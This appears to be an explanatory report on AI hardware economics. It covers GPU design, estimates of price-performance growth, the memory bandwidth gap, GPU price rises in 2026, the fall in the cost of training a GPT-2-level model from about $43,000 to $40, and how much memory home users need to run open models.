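A general-purpose processor has a few complex cores. Much of each core's area goes to caches, branch prediction and circuits that reorder instructions, all of which help a single program finish quickly. A GPU instead has thousands of simple arithmetic units, arranged in groups. All the units in a group carry out the same instruction at the same time, each on its own data, so they can share one set of control circuits. When some work is waiting for memory, the GPU switches to other work that is ready. This design suits computer graphics, where a program repeats one calculation for millions of pixels, and AI models, which mostly multiply large matrices (tables of numbers).

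GPU clock rates have hardly risen either. Nvidia's first GPU for data centres, the C870 of 2007, had 128 arithmetic units running at 1.35 GHz. The B300 of 2025 has about 20,000, running at about 1.9 GHz. Each unit can do one multiplication and one addition per cycle, so peak 32-bit speed rose from 0.35 trillion to nearly 80 trillion FLOP/s.

Smaller transistors made room for most of the extra units, but Nvidia also used more silicon and power. The B300 consists of two large chips joined together. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) gives its power as 1,100 watts, compared with 171 for the C870. GPUs kept improving after Dennard scaling ended, but the fastest ones became hotter and more expensive.

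### Circuits for multiplying matrices

In 2017 Nvidia added tensor cores, circuits that do nothing but multiply small matrices. The first version multiplied two 4 × 4 matrices of 16-bit numbers and added a third matrix in each cycle. The product has 16 entries, each the sum of four multiplications, so this takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. The first chip with tensor cores, the V100, had 640 of them running at 1.53 GHz:

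640 × 128 × 1.53 billion = 125 trillion operations per second

That was eight times the chip's 32-bit peak on its ordinary units. The extra speed took relatively little silicon and energy, because one instruction controls many operations and the chip uses each number in four multiplications after fetching it once. Later tensor cores handle larger matrices, so they reuse each number more. Tensor cores speed up only programs that multiply matrices.

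### Smaller number formats

The area of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. A 32-bit number has 24 binary digits of precision and the standard 16-bit number has 11, so a 32-bit multiplier needs almost five times the area. Numbers with fewer bits also take less time to move. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed. On the B300, going from 8 bits to 4 more than triples it, from 4,500 trillion to 14,000 trillion operations per second.

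AI models can tolerate such coarse numbers because each result is a sum of many products, in which rounding errors partly cancel. In 4-bit formats, groups of 16 or 32 numbers also share a scale factor, so one group can hold tiny values and another large ones.

Chips can gain only so much speed from using fewer bits per number. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and two more would leave a single bit. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years, a claim known as Huang's law. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that such calculations compare 16-bit speeds for old chips with 4-bit speeds for new ones, which nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. They consider it implausible that number formats can keep shrinking this way.

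Scientific users have gained less. The 64-bit speed of Nvidia's best data-centre GPUs peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has fallen since, because Nvidia now gives more of the chip to AI arithmetic.

### Estimates of price-performance

In 2022 the research group Epoch AI compared the peak 32-bit speeds and list prices of 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021. Speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72. For 26 models that researchers often used for machine learning, the doubling time was 2.07 years (1.54 to 3.13). For the GPUs that offered the most speed per dollar in each month, it was 2.95 years (2.54 to 3.52).

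The figure for machine-learning GPUs may not reflect faster technical progress. Its uncertainty interval includes the figure for all GPUs, and Epoch AI suspected that laboratories had moved to better GPUs as their budgets grew. Epoch AI settled on a doubling time of about 2.5 years and judged anything below two years implausible.

Epoch AI's 2026 estimate of the doubling time is 1.7 years (90 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 2.3), but it uses a different measure. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI divided the total peak speed of the AI chips sold by what buyers spent on them. The data cover 24 types of chip. Speed is in bit-operations, which are operations per second multiplied by the bits in each number, so a 4-bit operation counts for a quarter of a 16-bit one. On this measure, performance per dollar grew by 49 percent a year after inflation (90 percent confidence interval 36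 to 66 percent).

In a study from January 2026, Del Sozzo and colleagues collected data on 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025. Based on launch prices, not adjusted for inflation, performance per dollar rose by 41 percent a year for 16-bit arithmetic and 31 percent a year for 32-bit arithmetic.

| Estimate | Period | Measure | Yearly growth | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
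| Epoch AI 2022, all GPUs | 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 33% | 2.46 |
| Epoch AI 2022, machine-learning GPUs | 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 40% | 2.07 |
| Epoch AI 2022, top GPUs | 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 26% | 2.95 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 2007–2025 | 16-bit | 41% | 2.0 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 2007–2025 | 32-bit | 31% | 2.5 |
| Epoch AI 2026, weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | bit-operations | 49% | 1.7 |

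### Why the estimates differ

A study of list prices gives a GPU that hardly anyone bought the same weight as the H100, on which buyers spent about $23 billion in the third quarter of 2024. Weighting by spending shows what the average dollar bought, but it mixes technical progress with changes in the market. The H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia made for China because of American export rules, offered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. In early 2025 it accounted for a tenth of all spending, and without it the average performance per dollar for that quarter would have been 9 percent higher.

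Sellers' profit margins also affect the figures. Google's TPU v6e, an AI chip that Google designed for its own data centres, appears to offer 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, which combines B300 chips with a general-purpose processor. But Epoch AI priced the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, which no outside customer could have matched, while the price of the GB300 includes Nvidia's large margin. Stronger competition could reduce such margins and make AI arithmetic cheaper without any technical progress. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that AMD's best chip of 2025 was 12 percent faster than Nvidia's at 16-bit arithmetic, but they expect Nvidia's lead in software to keep most customers from switching.

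The fastest chips have gained speed more quickly than the average chip, but their prices have also risen faster. In the Nvidia data, the launch price of each year's fastest GPU rose by 23 percent a year, compared with 15 percent for all data-centre GPUs. As a result, performance per dollar grew two to three percentage points more slowly among the fastest chips. Which series is more relevant depends on the buyer, because a company that has to fit as much computing as possible into one building will pay extra for the fastest chip, whereas a hobbyist can choose whichever one offers the best value.

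The 49 percent figure is the most sensitive to the choice of dates. Performance per dollar grew by only 6 percent a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, while buyers were mainly ordering the H100. It then roughly doubled in a year as they moved to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, which includes the B200 and B300. By the end of 2025, Blackwell chips accounted for about 79 percent of spending. The series covers only one change of generation. Comparing its first and last quarters alone gives growth of 40 percent a year.

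The effect of the number format is easiest to see by comparing two chips. Epoch AI calculates that, after inflation, Nvidia's GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and has about 200 times the performance in bit-operations, so it offers 37 times as much performance per dollar. The table adds other measures from the chips' specifications, with speeds in trillions of operations per second and yearly growth over nine years.

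| Measure | P100 (2016) | GB300 (2025) | Gain | Gain per dollar | Yearly growth per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest format, all operations counted equally | 19 (16-bit) | 15,000 (4-bit) | 800× | 146× | 74% |
| Bit-operations | 300 | 60,000 | 200× | 37× | 49% |
| 16-bit operations | 19 | 2,500 | 134× | 24× | 43% |
| 32-bit operations on ordinary units | 9.3 | 80 | 9× | 1.6× | 5% |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 16 | 288 | 18× | 3.3× | 14% |
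| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 732 | 8,000 | 11× | 2× | 8% |

Growth between the same two chips is 74 percent a year or 5 percent a year, depending on which arithmetic is counted. The 74 percent figure follows the way makers advertise their chips, and a factor of six in that gain came from replacing 16-bit numbers with 4-bit ones. The 5 percent figure, for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, is the strictest comparison, but it is of little use for AI because people don't buy a GB300 for its 32-bit units.

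Even the label "32-bit" is ambiguous, because newer tensor cores accept 32-bit numbers but round them to about the precision of 16-bit numbers before multiplying. Del Sozzo and colleagues count these operations as 32-bit, which helps explain why their 32-bit growth rate is far above 5 percent. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* also uses 32-bit speeds and warns that AI training now mostly uses faster, less precise formats.

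The 16-bit rate of a little over 40 percent a year is the best summary of the past decade for the cost of training AI models, since laboratories used that format throughout. It is less reliable as a forecast, because much of the gain came from the one-time introduction of tensor cores.

### Memory has fallen behind

Memory has improved much more slowly than arithmetic. Across Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit speed grew by 62 percent a year, while memory capacity and bandwidth each grew by about 23 percent. Memory capacity per dollar grew by 9 percent a year and bandwidth per dollar by 8 percent, rates at which doubling takes eight to nine years.

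Ma and Patterson found that between 2012 and 2022 the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold and their bandwidth 17-fold, so smaller number formats alone do not explain the gap.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) kept the gap from growing even wider. The P100, the first Nvidia GPU to use it, had more than twice the bandwidth of the best earlier data-centre model but only half the memory. One HBM stack of the 2026 generation delivers up to 16 times the bandwidth of a stack from 2013, an increase of 24 percent a year. Nvidia has also doubled the number of stacks per GPU, from four on the V100 to eight on Blackwell.

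Adding stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) gets harder because they connect along the edges of the processor. Doubling a chip's length and width makes room for four times as many arithmetic units but only twice as many connections along its edges. HBM is also expensive. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of the component cost of AI chips rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent at the end of 2025.

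### Why a chip can sit idle

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, a conventional model uses each of its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, in one multiplication and one addition. There are too many parameters to keep on the processor, so the GPU has to read them from memory again for every token.

Suppose a model with 70 billion 8-bit parameters, which take up 70 gigabytes, runs on a B200. The chip has 192 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of about 8,000 gigabytes per second, according to Wing VC's *The AI Memory Stack*. It can perform at most about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

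time to read the parameters = 70 / 8,000 = 0.00875 seconds

time for the arithmetic = 140 billion / 4,500 trillion = 0.00003 seconds

The chip spends more than 99 percent of its time waiting for data and generates at most 114 tokens per second. Arithmetic units ten times as fast would make almost no difference. Storing the parameters in 4 bits each would double the speed, because the chip would have half as much data to read.

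Companies reduce the waste by serving many users at once. The GPU reads each parameter once and uses it for everyone's next token. If parameters were the only data, about 280 users would keep the arithmetic units in this example fully busy. But the chip must also store and read intermediate results for each conversation, and these grow with the length of the text. If they take up 1 gigabyte per user, only 122 users fit in memory alongside the model. Reading the full 192 gigabytes then takes 0.024 seconds and the arithmetic takes 0.004, so memory still limits output and the arithmetic units are busy about 16 percent of the time. The chip generates about 45 times as much text as it did for one user.

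Reading a prompt is different, because the model can process all its tokens together. For a 2,000-token prompt, the arithmetic takes about seven times as long as reading the parameters from memory. Training is similar. Faster arithmetic therefore lowers the cost of training and of reading long documents much more than the cost of writing long answers. Ma and Patterson point out that models that write long chains of reasoning before answering make the memory problem worse.

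Capacity for running AI has nevertheless grown faster than peak arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Both figures include purchases of additional chips, so neither measures price-performance. But the difference suggests that better software and systems of closely connected chips are making up for part of the memory gap.

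### GPU prices in 2026

The estimates above end in 2025. During 2026, demand from AI companies and the memory shortage pushed up prices for consumer cards and for rented data-centre chips.

| Product | Earlier price | Later price | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeForce RTX 5090, US retail | $1,999 (list, 2025) | $6,599 (November 2026) | +230% |
| GeForce RTX 5050, US retail | $249 (list, 2025) | $420 (October 2026) | +69% |
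| H100, purchase | $26,000 (2025) | $25,000–35,000 (July 2026) | −4% to +35% |
| H100, one-year rental, per hour | $1.70 (October 2025) | $2.35 (March 2026) | +38% |
| B200, rental, per hour | $2.31 (March 2026) | $9.52 (November 2026) | +312% |

Consumer graphics card prices rose 35 percent in three months, according to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), which tracks the cheapest card in stock in each of ten countries. The increases varied widely by country. The RTX 5050, Nvidia's entry-level card, cost 41 percent more than its list price on average across the ten countries, but 68 percent more in the United States.

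The RTX 5090's price rose the most. TechSpot's *A standard RTX 5090 now costs $5,090* (2026) reported that price at the start of September. By mid-November the cheapest one at the American retailer Newegg cost $6,599, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*. At that price a dollar buys 16 billion 32-bit FLOP/s, about the same as with the GeForce GTX 1080 Ti at its launch in 2017. Prices may have peaked, since Schilling's *GeForce RTX 5090* reported by the end of November that they were falling again.

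Data-centre chips have no public list price, so there is less evidence of what buyers pay. Epoch AI put the typical price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) reported asking prices of $25,000 to $35,000 in July. Spheron rents out GPUs, so it benefits if buying them looks expensive, and large customers often pay less than the asking price. Still, the slow decline in price appears to have stopped, four years after the chip's launch.

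Rental prices show the change more clearly. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the rate for a one-year H100 contract rose by almost 40 percent between October 2025 and March 2026, and that capacity without a contract had sold out. In mid-October 2026 customers paid an average of about $2.74 an hour for an H100, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A year at $2.74 an hour costs $24,000, nearly the chip's 2025 purchase price, though an owner must also pay for a server, a building and electricity.

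Providers' list prices also rose. IntuitionLabs found that between August and October, Amazon's rate for H100s reserved and paid for in advance rose from $5.19 to $5.97 an hour, and the rental company Runpod's rate rose from $3.29 to $3.99. Scott (2026) reported that another provider, Nebius, raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia GPUs by 17 to 21 percent from 1 October.

Rental prices for the newest chips rose faster. Tunguz (2026), in *GPU Spot Prices Surge 114% in Six Weeks*, reported that the B200's short-term rental price rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 in late April. By 28 November it was $9.52, and the B300 cost $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The November prices are estimates and may have been calculated differently from the spring prices, so the fourfold rise since early March is approximate.

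At these rates, a newer chip is not always better value. The B200 costs about 3.5 times as much per hour as the H100 did in October, but it is only 2.3 times as fast at 8-bit arithmetic, so it does about a third less of it per dollar. The B200 has the advantage for work that can use its 4-bit format, which the H100 lacks, and for models that need its larger memory.

Rental prices have fallen for some older chips and risen for others. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the advertised rates of 75 providers. From October 2024 to November 2026, the median for chips released between 2020 and 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60 an hour, while the median for chips released before 2020 fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The median for the newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45, partly because it came to include Blackwell chips, which providers were not yet renting out in October 2024.

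The setback was larger for people who buy their own hardware. The rise in one-year H100 contract prices by March cancelled about ten months of progress at 49 percent a year. The RTX 5090's rise to 3.3 times its list price cancelled about four years of progress at the doubling time of 2.46 years that Epoch AI found for GPUs in general.

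## Training GPT-2 again, 2019 to 2026

The cost of training an AI model depends on both the price of arithmetic and the number of operations needed, which researchers keep finding ways to reduce. The best-documented example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. Training it cost about $43,000 at the time. By March 2026, training a model with a similar score on a set of standard tests cost about $40.

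### The training run of 2019

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next token of a text from the tokens before it. Its largest version has 1.5 billion parameters. Synced (2019) reported that it could write realistic paragraphs, and could translate, summarise and answer questions without training data made for those tasks. Radford (2019), the paper that introduced the model, suggested that earlier systems generalised badly largely because developers trained each one on a single task.

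OpenAI used 256 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips, which rented for $256 an hour at list price. The company didn't disclose how long the training took. The usual figure of one week comes from a Reddit discussion and a model card on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The standard estimate of the cost is therefore

32 units × 168 hours × $8 = $43,008

nanochat's *Leaderboard*, a record of attempts to match GPT-2, calls these units chips, but they were boards with four chips each. According to Google Cloud's *TPU v3*, each chip has two cores, and TechTarget reported in 2019 that a rental unit held four chips. The 256 cores therefore made up 128 chips on 32 boards. Google's price list charged $8 an hour per board, which agrees with the $32 an hour that Data Center Knowledge's *You Can Now Rent an Entire AI Supercomputer from Google Cloud* gives for 32 cores. Mistakes about the unit change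 the answer a lot. An early estimate quoted in sharemywin's *Ask HN*, an online discussion, took the 256 cores for 256 boards and arrived at $2,048 an hour, eight times too much. Thirty-two single chips would have cost only about $10,800 for the week.

The $43,000 covers one successful run at list price. A commenter in the same discussion suggested multiplying it by 10 or 100 to allow for the trial runs that developers need to find good settings. Google Cloud also rented the same boards for $2.40 an hour to customers who accepted interruptions, which would have cut the cost of the week-long run to $12,900.

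### From $672 to $40

In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had since left, matched GPT-2 for $672 by renting a machine with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs for about a day. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy as saying that he did it again in January 2026, in 3.04 hours and for about $73. The later run used nanochat, Karpathy's free program for training small language models.

Karpathy described this as a 600-fold fall in cost over seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the cost halved about every nine months. It fell about 2.3-fold a year between 2019 and 2024, then about threefold a year over the next two years.

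Others soon helped lower the time further. The table prices each record at $24 an hour for the whole machine, the rate nanochat uses.

| Date (2026) | Hours | Cost | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 3.04 | $73 | |
| 2 February | 2.91 | $70 | 8-bit numbers in most matrix multiplications |
| 5 February | 2.76 | $66 | Twice as much text per training step |
| 3 March | 2.02 | $48 | A different collection of training text |
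| 9 March | 1.80 | $43 | Improvements found by an AI agent |
| 14 March | 1.65 | $40 | More improvements found by an AI agent |

The last row comes from *Nanochat*, programmerraja's guide to the program. *Nanochat* and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), published in October, still give the cost as $48, but that figure is for the two-hour run. At $40, the cost has fallen about 1,100-fold since 2019.

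nanochat also mentions a price of about $15 for two hours on spot machines, which the provider can take back at any time. It would be misleading to set this against the $43,000. The matching price for 2019 is the $12,900 for interruptible boards, and the fall is then 860-fold, close to the 900-fold fall for the same run at ordinary rates. The rise in GPU rents during 2026 has undone only a little of the gain. At the median advertised H100 rate of October, $3.53 an hour, the 1.65-hour run costs $47.

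People with a somewhat larger budget can now go well beyond GPT-2. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) describes an evening project that trained a 3.8-billion-parameter model in 43 hours on eight rented B200 GPUs. Vergnes paid about $2.90 per GPU-hour. At $9.52 per GPU-hour, the estimated short-term price in late November, the same run would cost about $3,300.

### What counts as matching GPT-2

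The 2024 run had to match GPT-2 on one test, HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage. The 2026 runs have to beat GPT-2's CORE score, which combines 22 tests of reading, general knowledge, science questions and everyday reasoning. CORE first corrects each test for guessing and then takes the average:

score on one test = (accuracy − accuracy by chance) / (1 − accuracy by chance)

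Guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1, so a model that answers 40 percent of four-choice questions correctly scores (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.20. GPT-2 scores 0.2565. Karpathy compares talking to a model of this level to talking to a kindergartener.

Scores vary between runs of the same recipe. Karpathy repeated the run of 3 March seven times and got scores from 0.251 to 0.268. Three scored below GPT-2. The average was 0.0006 above GPT-2's score, too small a margin to establish from seven runs that the recipe matches it. The evidence is stronger for the record of 9 March, because five runs averaged 0.269.

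Two models with the same CORE score can also differ in other ways. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on text from pages that Reddit users linked to. The January 2026 model was trained on FineWeb-Edu, a set of web text filtered for educational value. This text probably resembles many of the test questions more closely than GPT-2's did. Changing the text again in March cut the training time by 27 percent. Some of the fall in cost may therefore come from using text that suits the tests, and a model that had to equal GPT-2 at everything might cost more.

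### Hardware, operations and use of the chips

Three things determine the cost of a training run:

cost = operations / (peak operations per dollar × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that they achieve. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Karpathy estimates that GPT-2 processed about 100 billion tokens, probably by going through its text about ten times. That comes to 6 × 1.5 billion parameters × 100 billion tokens, or 9 × 10^20 operations. The 2024 run needed about 30 billion tokens, or 2.7 × 10^20 operations, and nanochat's log for January 2026 records 4.3 × 10^19 operations.

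At peak speed, a dollar bought 5.5 times as many operations on an H100 in 2024 as on a TPU v3 board in 2019. This compares ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, which the 2024 run used. The TPU board cost $8 an hour, and Tom's Hardware gives its speed as 420 trillion FLOP/s. The H100 cost about $3.44 an hour, and MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* puts its peak at about 990 trillion. Google now rates the TPU v3 at 123 trillion per chip, or 492 trillion per board, which would lower the gain to 4.7-fold. Using the 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in Nvidia's specifications for the H100 would overstate the gain as 11-fold, because the chip reaches that speed only with 8-bit numbers, or with 16-bit numbers when half of them are zeros that it can skip.

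The smaller figure, a 5.5-fold gain in five years, also fits the wider record better. It works out to 41 percent a year, the same rate Del Sozzo and colleagues found for 16-bit arithmetic per dollar of purchase price, while an elevenfold gain would be 62 percent a year. The table shows how the fall in cost breaks down when the H100 is rated at 990 trillion.

| Period | Total fall in cost | More peak speed per dollar | Fewer operations | Better utilisation |
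|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2024 | 64× | 5.5× | 3.3× | 3.5× |
| 2024 to January 2026 | 9.2× | 1.15× | 6.2× | 1.3× |
| 2019 to January 2026 | 590× | 6.3× | 21× | 4.5× |

With the higher H100 speed, better utilisation would account for only a 1.8-fold gain up to 2024, instead of 3.5-fold. After 2024, hardware contributed little to further gains because Karpathy used the same type of GPU at a slightly lower rental price.

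The least certain number is GPT-2's token count, which could be wrong by a factor of three either way. If the model processed 300 billion tokens, the number of operations has fallen 62-fold since 2019 and utilisation has risen only 1.5-fold. Errors in these two figures cancel, so the total and the hardware column stay the same.

On these figures, OpenAI's chips ran at about 11 percent of their peak in 2019, and Karpathy's ran at about 39 percent in 2024 and 50 percent in January 2026. Utilisation can't exceed 100 percent, so it can at most double again. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that even holding it steady takes effort, because faster chips and larger groups of chips are harder to keep busy.

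The January 2026 model took 21 times fewer operations to train than GPT-2 because it learned from 11 times fewer tokens (about 8.8 billion) and used 1.8 times fewer operations on each. Karpathy (2026), in *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, attributes the reduction to better text, changes to the model's design and a new optimizer called Muon. An optimizer is the rule for changing a model's parameters in response to its errors.

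### The contest to train faster

Many of these improvements came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) as quickly as possible on eight H100s. The model has to reach a loss of 3.28 on text it has not seen, which means it gives the correct next token a probability of about 4 percent on average. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. These records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup on the same hardware.

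That is more than sixfold a year, but the contest started from code close to the 2019 design, so early contestants could add several years of published research within months. By January 2025 the record was 3 minutes, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, and it stayed there until July. METR classified the records and attributed a 6.7-fold gain to techniques contestants took directly from papers or software libraries, a threefold gain to techniques they adapted, and a 1.6-fold gain to techniques they invented.

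A 31-fold gain over the seven years since GPT-2 is about 1.6-fold a year. METR cites two analyses that both found the number of operations needed falling 1.6-fold to 1.7-fold a year, or halving about every 18 months. This rate applies to a fixed model size and fixed training text, so it leaves out gains from better text. The two analyses differ much more on the total gain since 2019. One finds a 707-fold speed-up on fixed hardware, including faster execution, and the other a 75-fold reduction in cost.

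The contest rewards tuning every setting to one model size, one collection of text and one loss, so some of the contestants' tricks may not work elsewhere. Karpathy tried many of them in nanochat, and not all of them helped. The larger model's 21-fold reduction in operations is smaller than the contest's 31-fold gain, even though it includes the benefit of better text. This suggests that some of the contest's gain did not carry over to the larger model, but the evidence is weak because GPT-2's token count is uncertain.

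It is also unclear how much carries over from the contest to models a thousand times larger. The computing company Prime Intellect, which has run AI agents on it, is not strongly convinced that the contest's methods would be useful in real training. But developers used at least one of them, Muon, to train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

The price of a record run leaves out the contestants' time and the failed experiments that went into finding the recipe. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes such a search in a version of the contest that counts training steps. AI agents made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 hours on H200 GPUs to lower the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, or by 2 percent. At $3 an hour, that is about $42,000, roughly what GPT-2's training cost in 2019. Someone who repeats the $40 run gets the results of this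 search for free, but the first developer of a new capability has to pay for the search.

### Training at the prices of the past

At its peak speed, a Cray-2 from 1985 would have needed about 15,000 years to do the operations in GPT-2's original training. Finishing in a week would have required about 780,000 of the machines, with a total list price of almost $14 trillion, more than three times the output of the US economy that year. With the training recipe of January 2026, one Cray-2 would need about 720 years. The machine's 2 gigabytes of memory would be too small in either case, since training a model with 1.5 billion parameters takes about 24 gigabytes with standard methods.

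At the speed ASCI Red reached on LINPACK in June 1997, GPT-2's original training would have taken 21 years, but the 2026 recipe would have taken about one year. The machine also had plenty of memory. Titan, the fastest supercomputer of 2012, could have completed the 2026 recipe in less than two hours at a quarter of its peak speed. So by 2012, and arguably by 1997, the lack of methods and text was at least as much of an obstacle to a model like GPT-2 as the hardware was.

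MIT FutureTech nevertheless argues that hardware held AI back for most of its history. Claude Shannon had already described predicting English text statistically in 1948, and Frank Rosenblatt invented an early artificial neuron in 1957. On this view, researchers with more computing power would have found the remaining ideas sooner, and cheap computers were also needed to create the internet's supply of text. The contest gives this view some support, because finding a training recipe takes far more computing than using it once.

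To show how far away modern AI was, MIT FutureTech calculated the cost of 10^26 operations, the number it estimates is needed to train one of Anthropic's Claude Opus models. It calculated the cost per operation for each of the two old machines by adding the purchase price to the cost of electricity, dividing by the number of operations the machine could do in its lifetime, and adjusting for inflation.

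| Year | Hardware | Assumptions | Cost in 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | ENIAC | 500 FLOP/s for 9 years | $9 billion trillion |
| 2012 | Titan | 25% of peak for 7 years | $12 billion |
| 2026 | Rented H100s | 40% of peak, $1.50 an hour | $105 million |

The first sum is about 70 million times the world's current yearly output. The last sum is probably too low for late 2026. Customers paid an average of $2.74 an hour for an H100 in October, and at that price the cost would be $192 million.

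MIT FutureTech says the cost of computing fell 719 trillion-fold from 1946 to 2012, but its own cost figures imply 719 billion-fold. It also calls the efficiency gains since 2012 minimal, because the cost fell only 114-fold. Most of that contrast comes from comparing 66 years with 14. Operations per dollar grew by about 51 percent a year in the first period and 40 percent a year in the second, or 34 percent at October's rents. Growth in hardware spending changed much more, from 1.5-fold a year before 2012 to 4.3-fold a year afterwards, according to MIT FutureTech.

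If operations per dollar keep growing by 40 percent a year, an individual with $1,000 will be able to afford the $105 million run in about 34 years. If the run's cost falls 2.5-fold a year, as GPT-2's did, it will take about 13 years. The shorter figure is optimistic, because part of GPT-2's fall in cost came from raising utilisation from 11 to 50 percent, and a run that already uses 40 percent of its chips' peak can't improve that much.

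## Running strong language models on home computers

Running a trained model takes far less computing than training it, so people can run models at home that they could not afford to train. The main limit is memory. In 2025, models that fitted on one consumer graphics card scored as well as the best models from about 6 to 12 months earlier, and more limited evidence from 2026 suggests a similar lag.

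### Running a model and training one

Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, while training takes about six per parameter for each token, and the training text can contain tens of trillions of tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion of them for each token. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 4.8 × 10^24 operations. A 1,000-token answer takes 2 × 22 billion × 1,000, or 4.4 × 10^13, operations, so training took as much arithmetic as about 110 billion answers. At the RTX 5090's 32-bit peak of 105 trillion FLOP/s, the arithmetic for one answer would take less than half a second, and the arithmetic for training would take more than 1,400 years.

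Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. A small part of the model chooses which groups of parameters, called "experts", to apply to each token. This reduces arithmetic and reading from memory, but the computer still has to store every expert because the next token may need different ones. Qwen3-235B-A22B takes up about 118 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. The RTX 5090 can do arithmetic more than fast enough for this model, but its 32 gigabytes of memory are too small to hold it.

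### How much memory a model needs

memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory

Developers usually release models at 16 or 8 bits per parameter, and home users compress them to about 4 bits, or half a byte. The table leaves out working memory and uses retail DDR5 prices from September 2025 ($3.75 per gigabyte) and November 2026 (about $21).

| Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | Price in September 2025 | Price in November 2026 |
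|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 15 gigabytes | $56 | $315 |
| 1 trillion | 500 gigabytes | $1,875 | $10,500 |

The shortage that data centres helped cause has therefore added more than $8,000 to the price of running a trillion-parameter model at home. The buyer also needs a workstation or server that can hold that much memory, and ordinary DRAM is slow. At 100 gigabytes per second, a typical speed for a desktop, reading all 500 gigabytes takes five seconds per token. A mixture-of-experts model that uses 55 billion parameters at a time reads only 27.5 gigabytes per token, so it could reach 3.6 tokens per second. Graphics cards are much faster, but holding the trillion parameters would take 16 RTX 5090s, which would cost about $32,000 at list price or $106,000 at mid-November 2026 prices.

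Working memory mostly holds the KV cache, the intermediate results that the model keeps for each token of the conversation. Epoch AI assumed about 7 gigabytes for a conversation of 8,000 tokens, plus 2 gigabytes for the software. It also counted 0.54 bytes per parameter, a typical figure for 4-bit models, which store scale factors in addition to the 0.5 bytes for each parameter. On these assumptions, a 24-gigabyte RTX 4090 can hold a model of up to about 27 billion parameters, and an RTX 5090 can hold one of up to about 40 billion. Models that reason at length before answering need a larger cache. At 20,000 tokens it takes up about 16 gigabytes, which lowers the RTX 5090's limit to about 25 billion parameters, although newer designs can shrink the cache.

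### Frontier scores on a consumer GPU

In August 2025 Epoch AI used these limits to estimate how long frontier performance takes to reach a home computer. It picked the best open-weight models that would fit on an RTX 4090, or on an RTX 5090 once that card was on sale. It fitted one straight line to their scores over time and another to the scores of the best models of any size. Its estimate of the lag is the average time between the two lines.

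| Benchmark | What it measures | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Answers to very hard science questions | 7.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 7.3 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of tests, including the two above | 6.3 |
| LM Arena | Users' votes between two models' answers | 12.4 |

EXAONE 4.0 32B, from the Korean company LG, scored 74 percent on GPQA-Diamond in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75 percent in December 2024.

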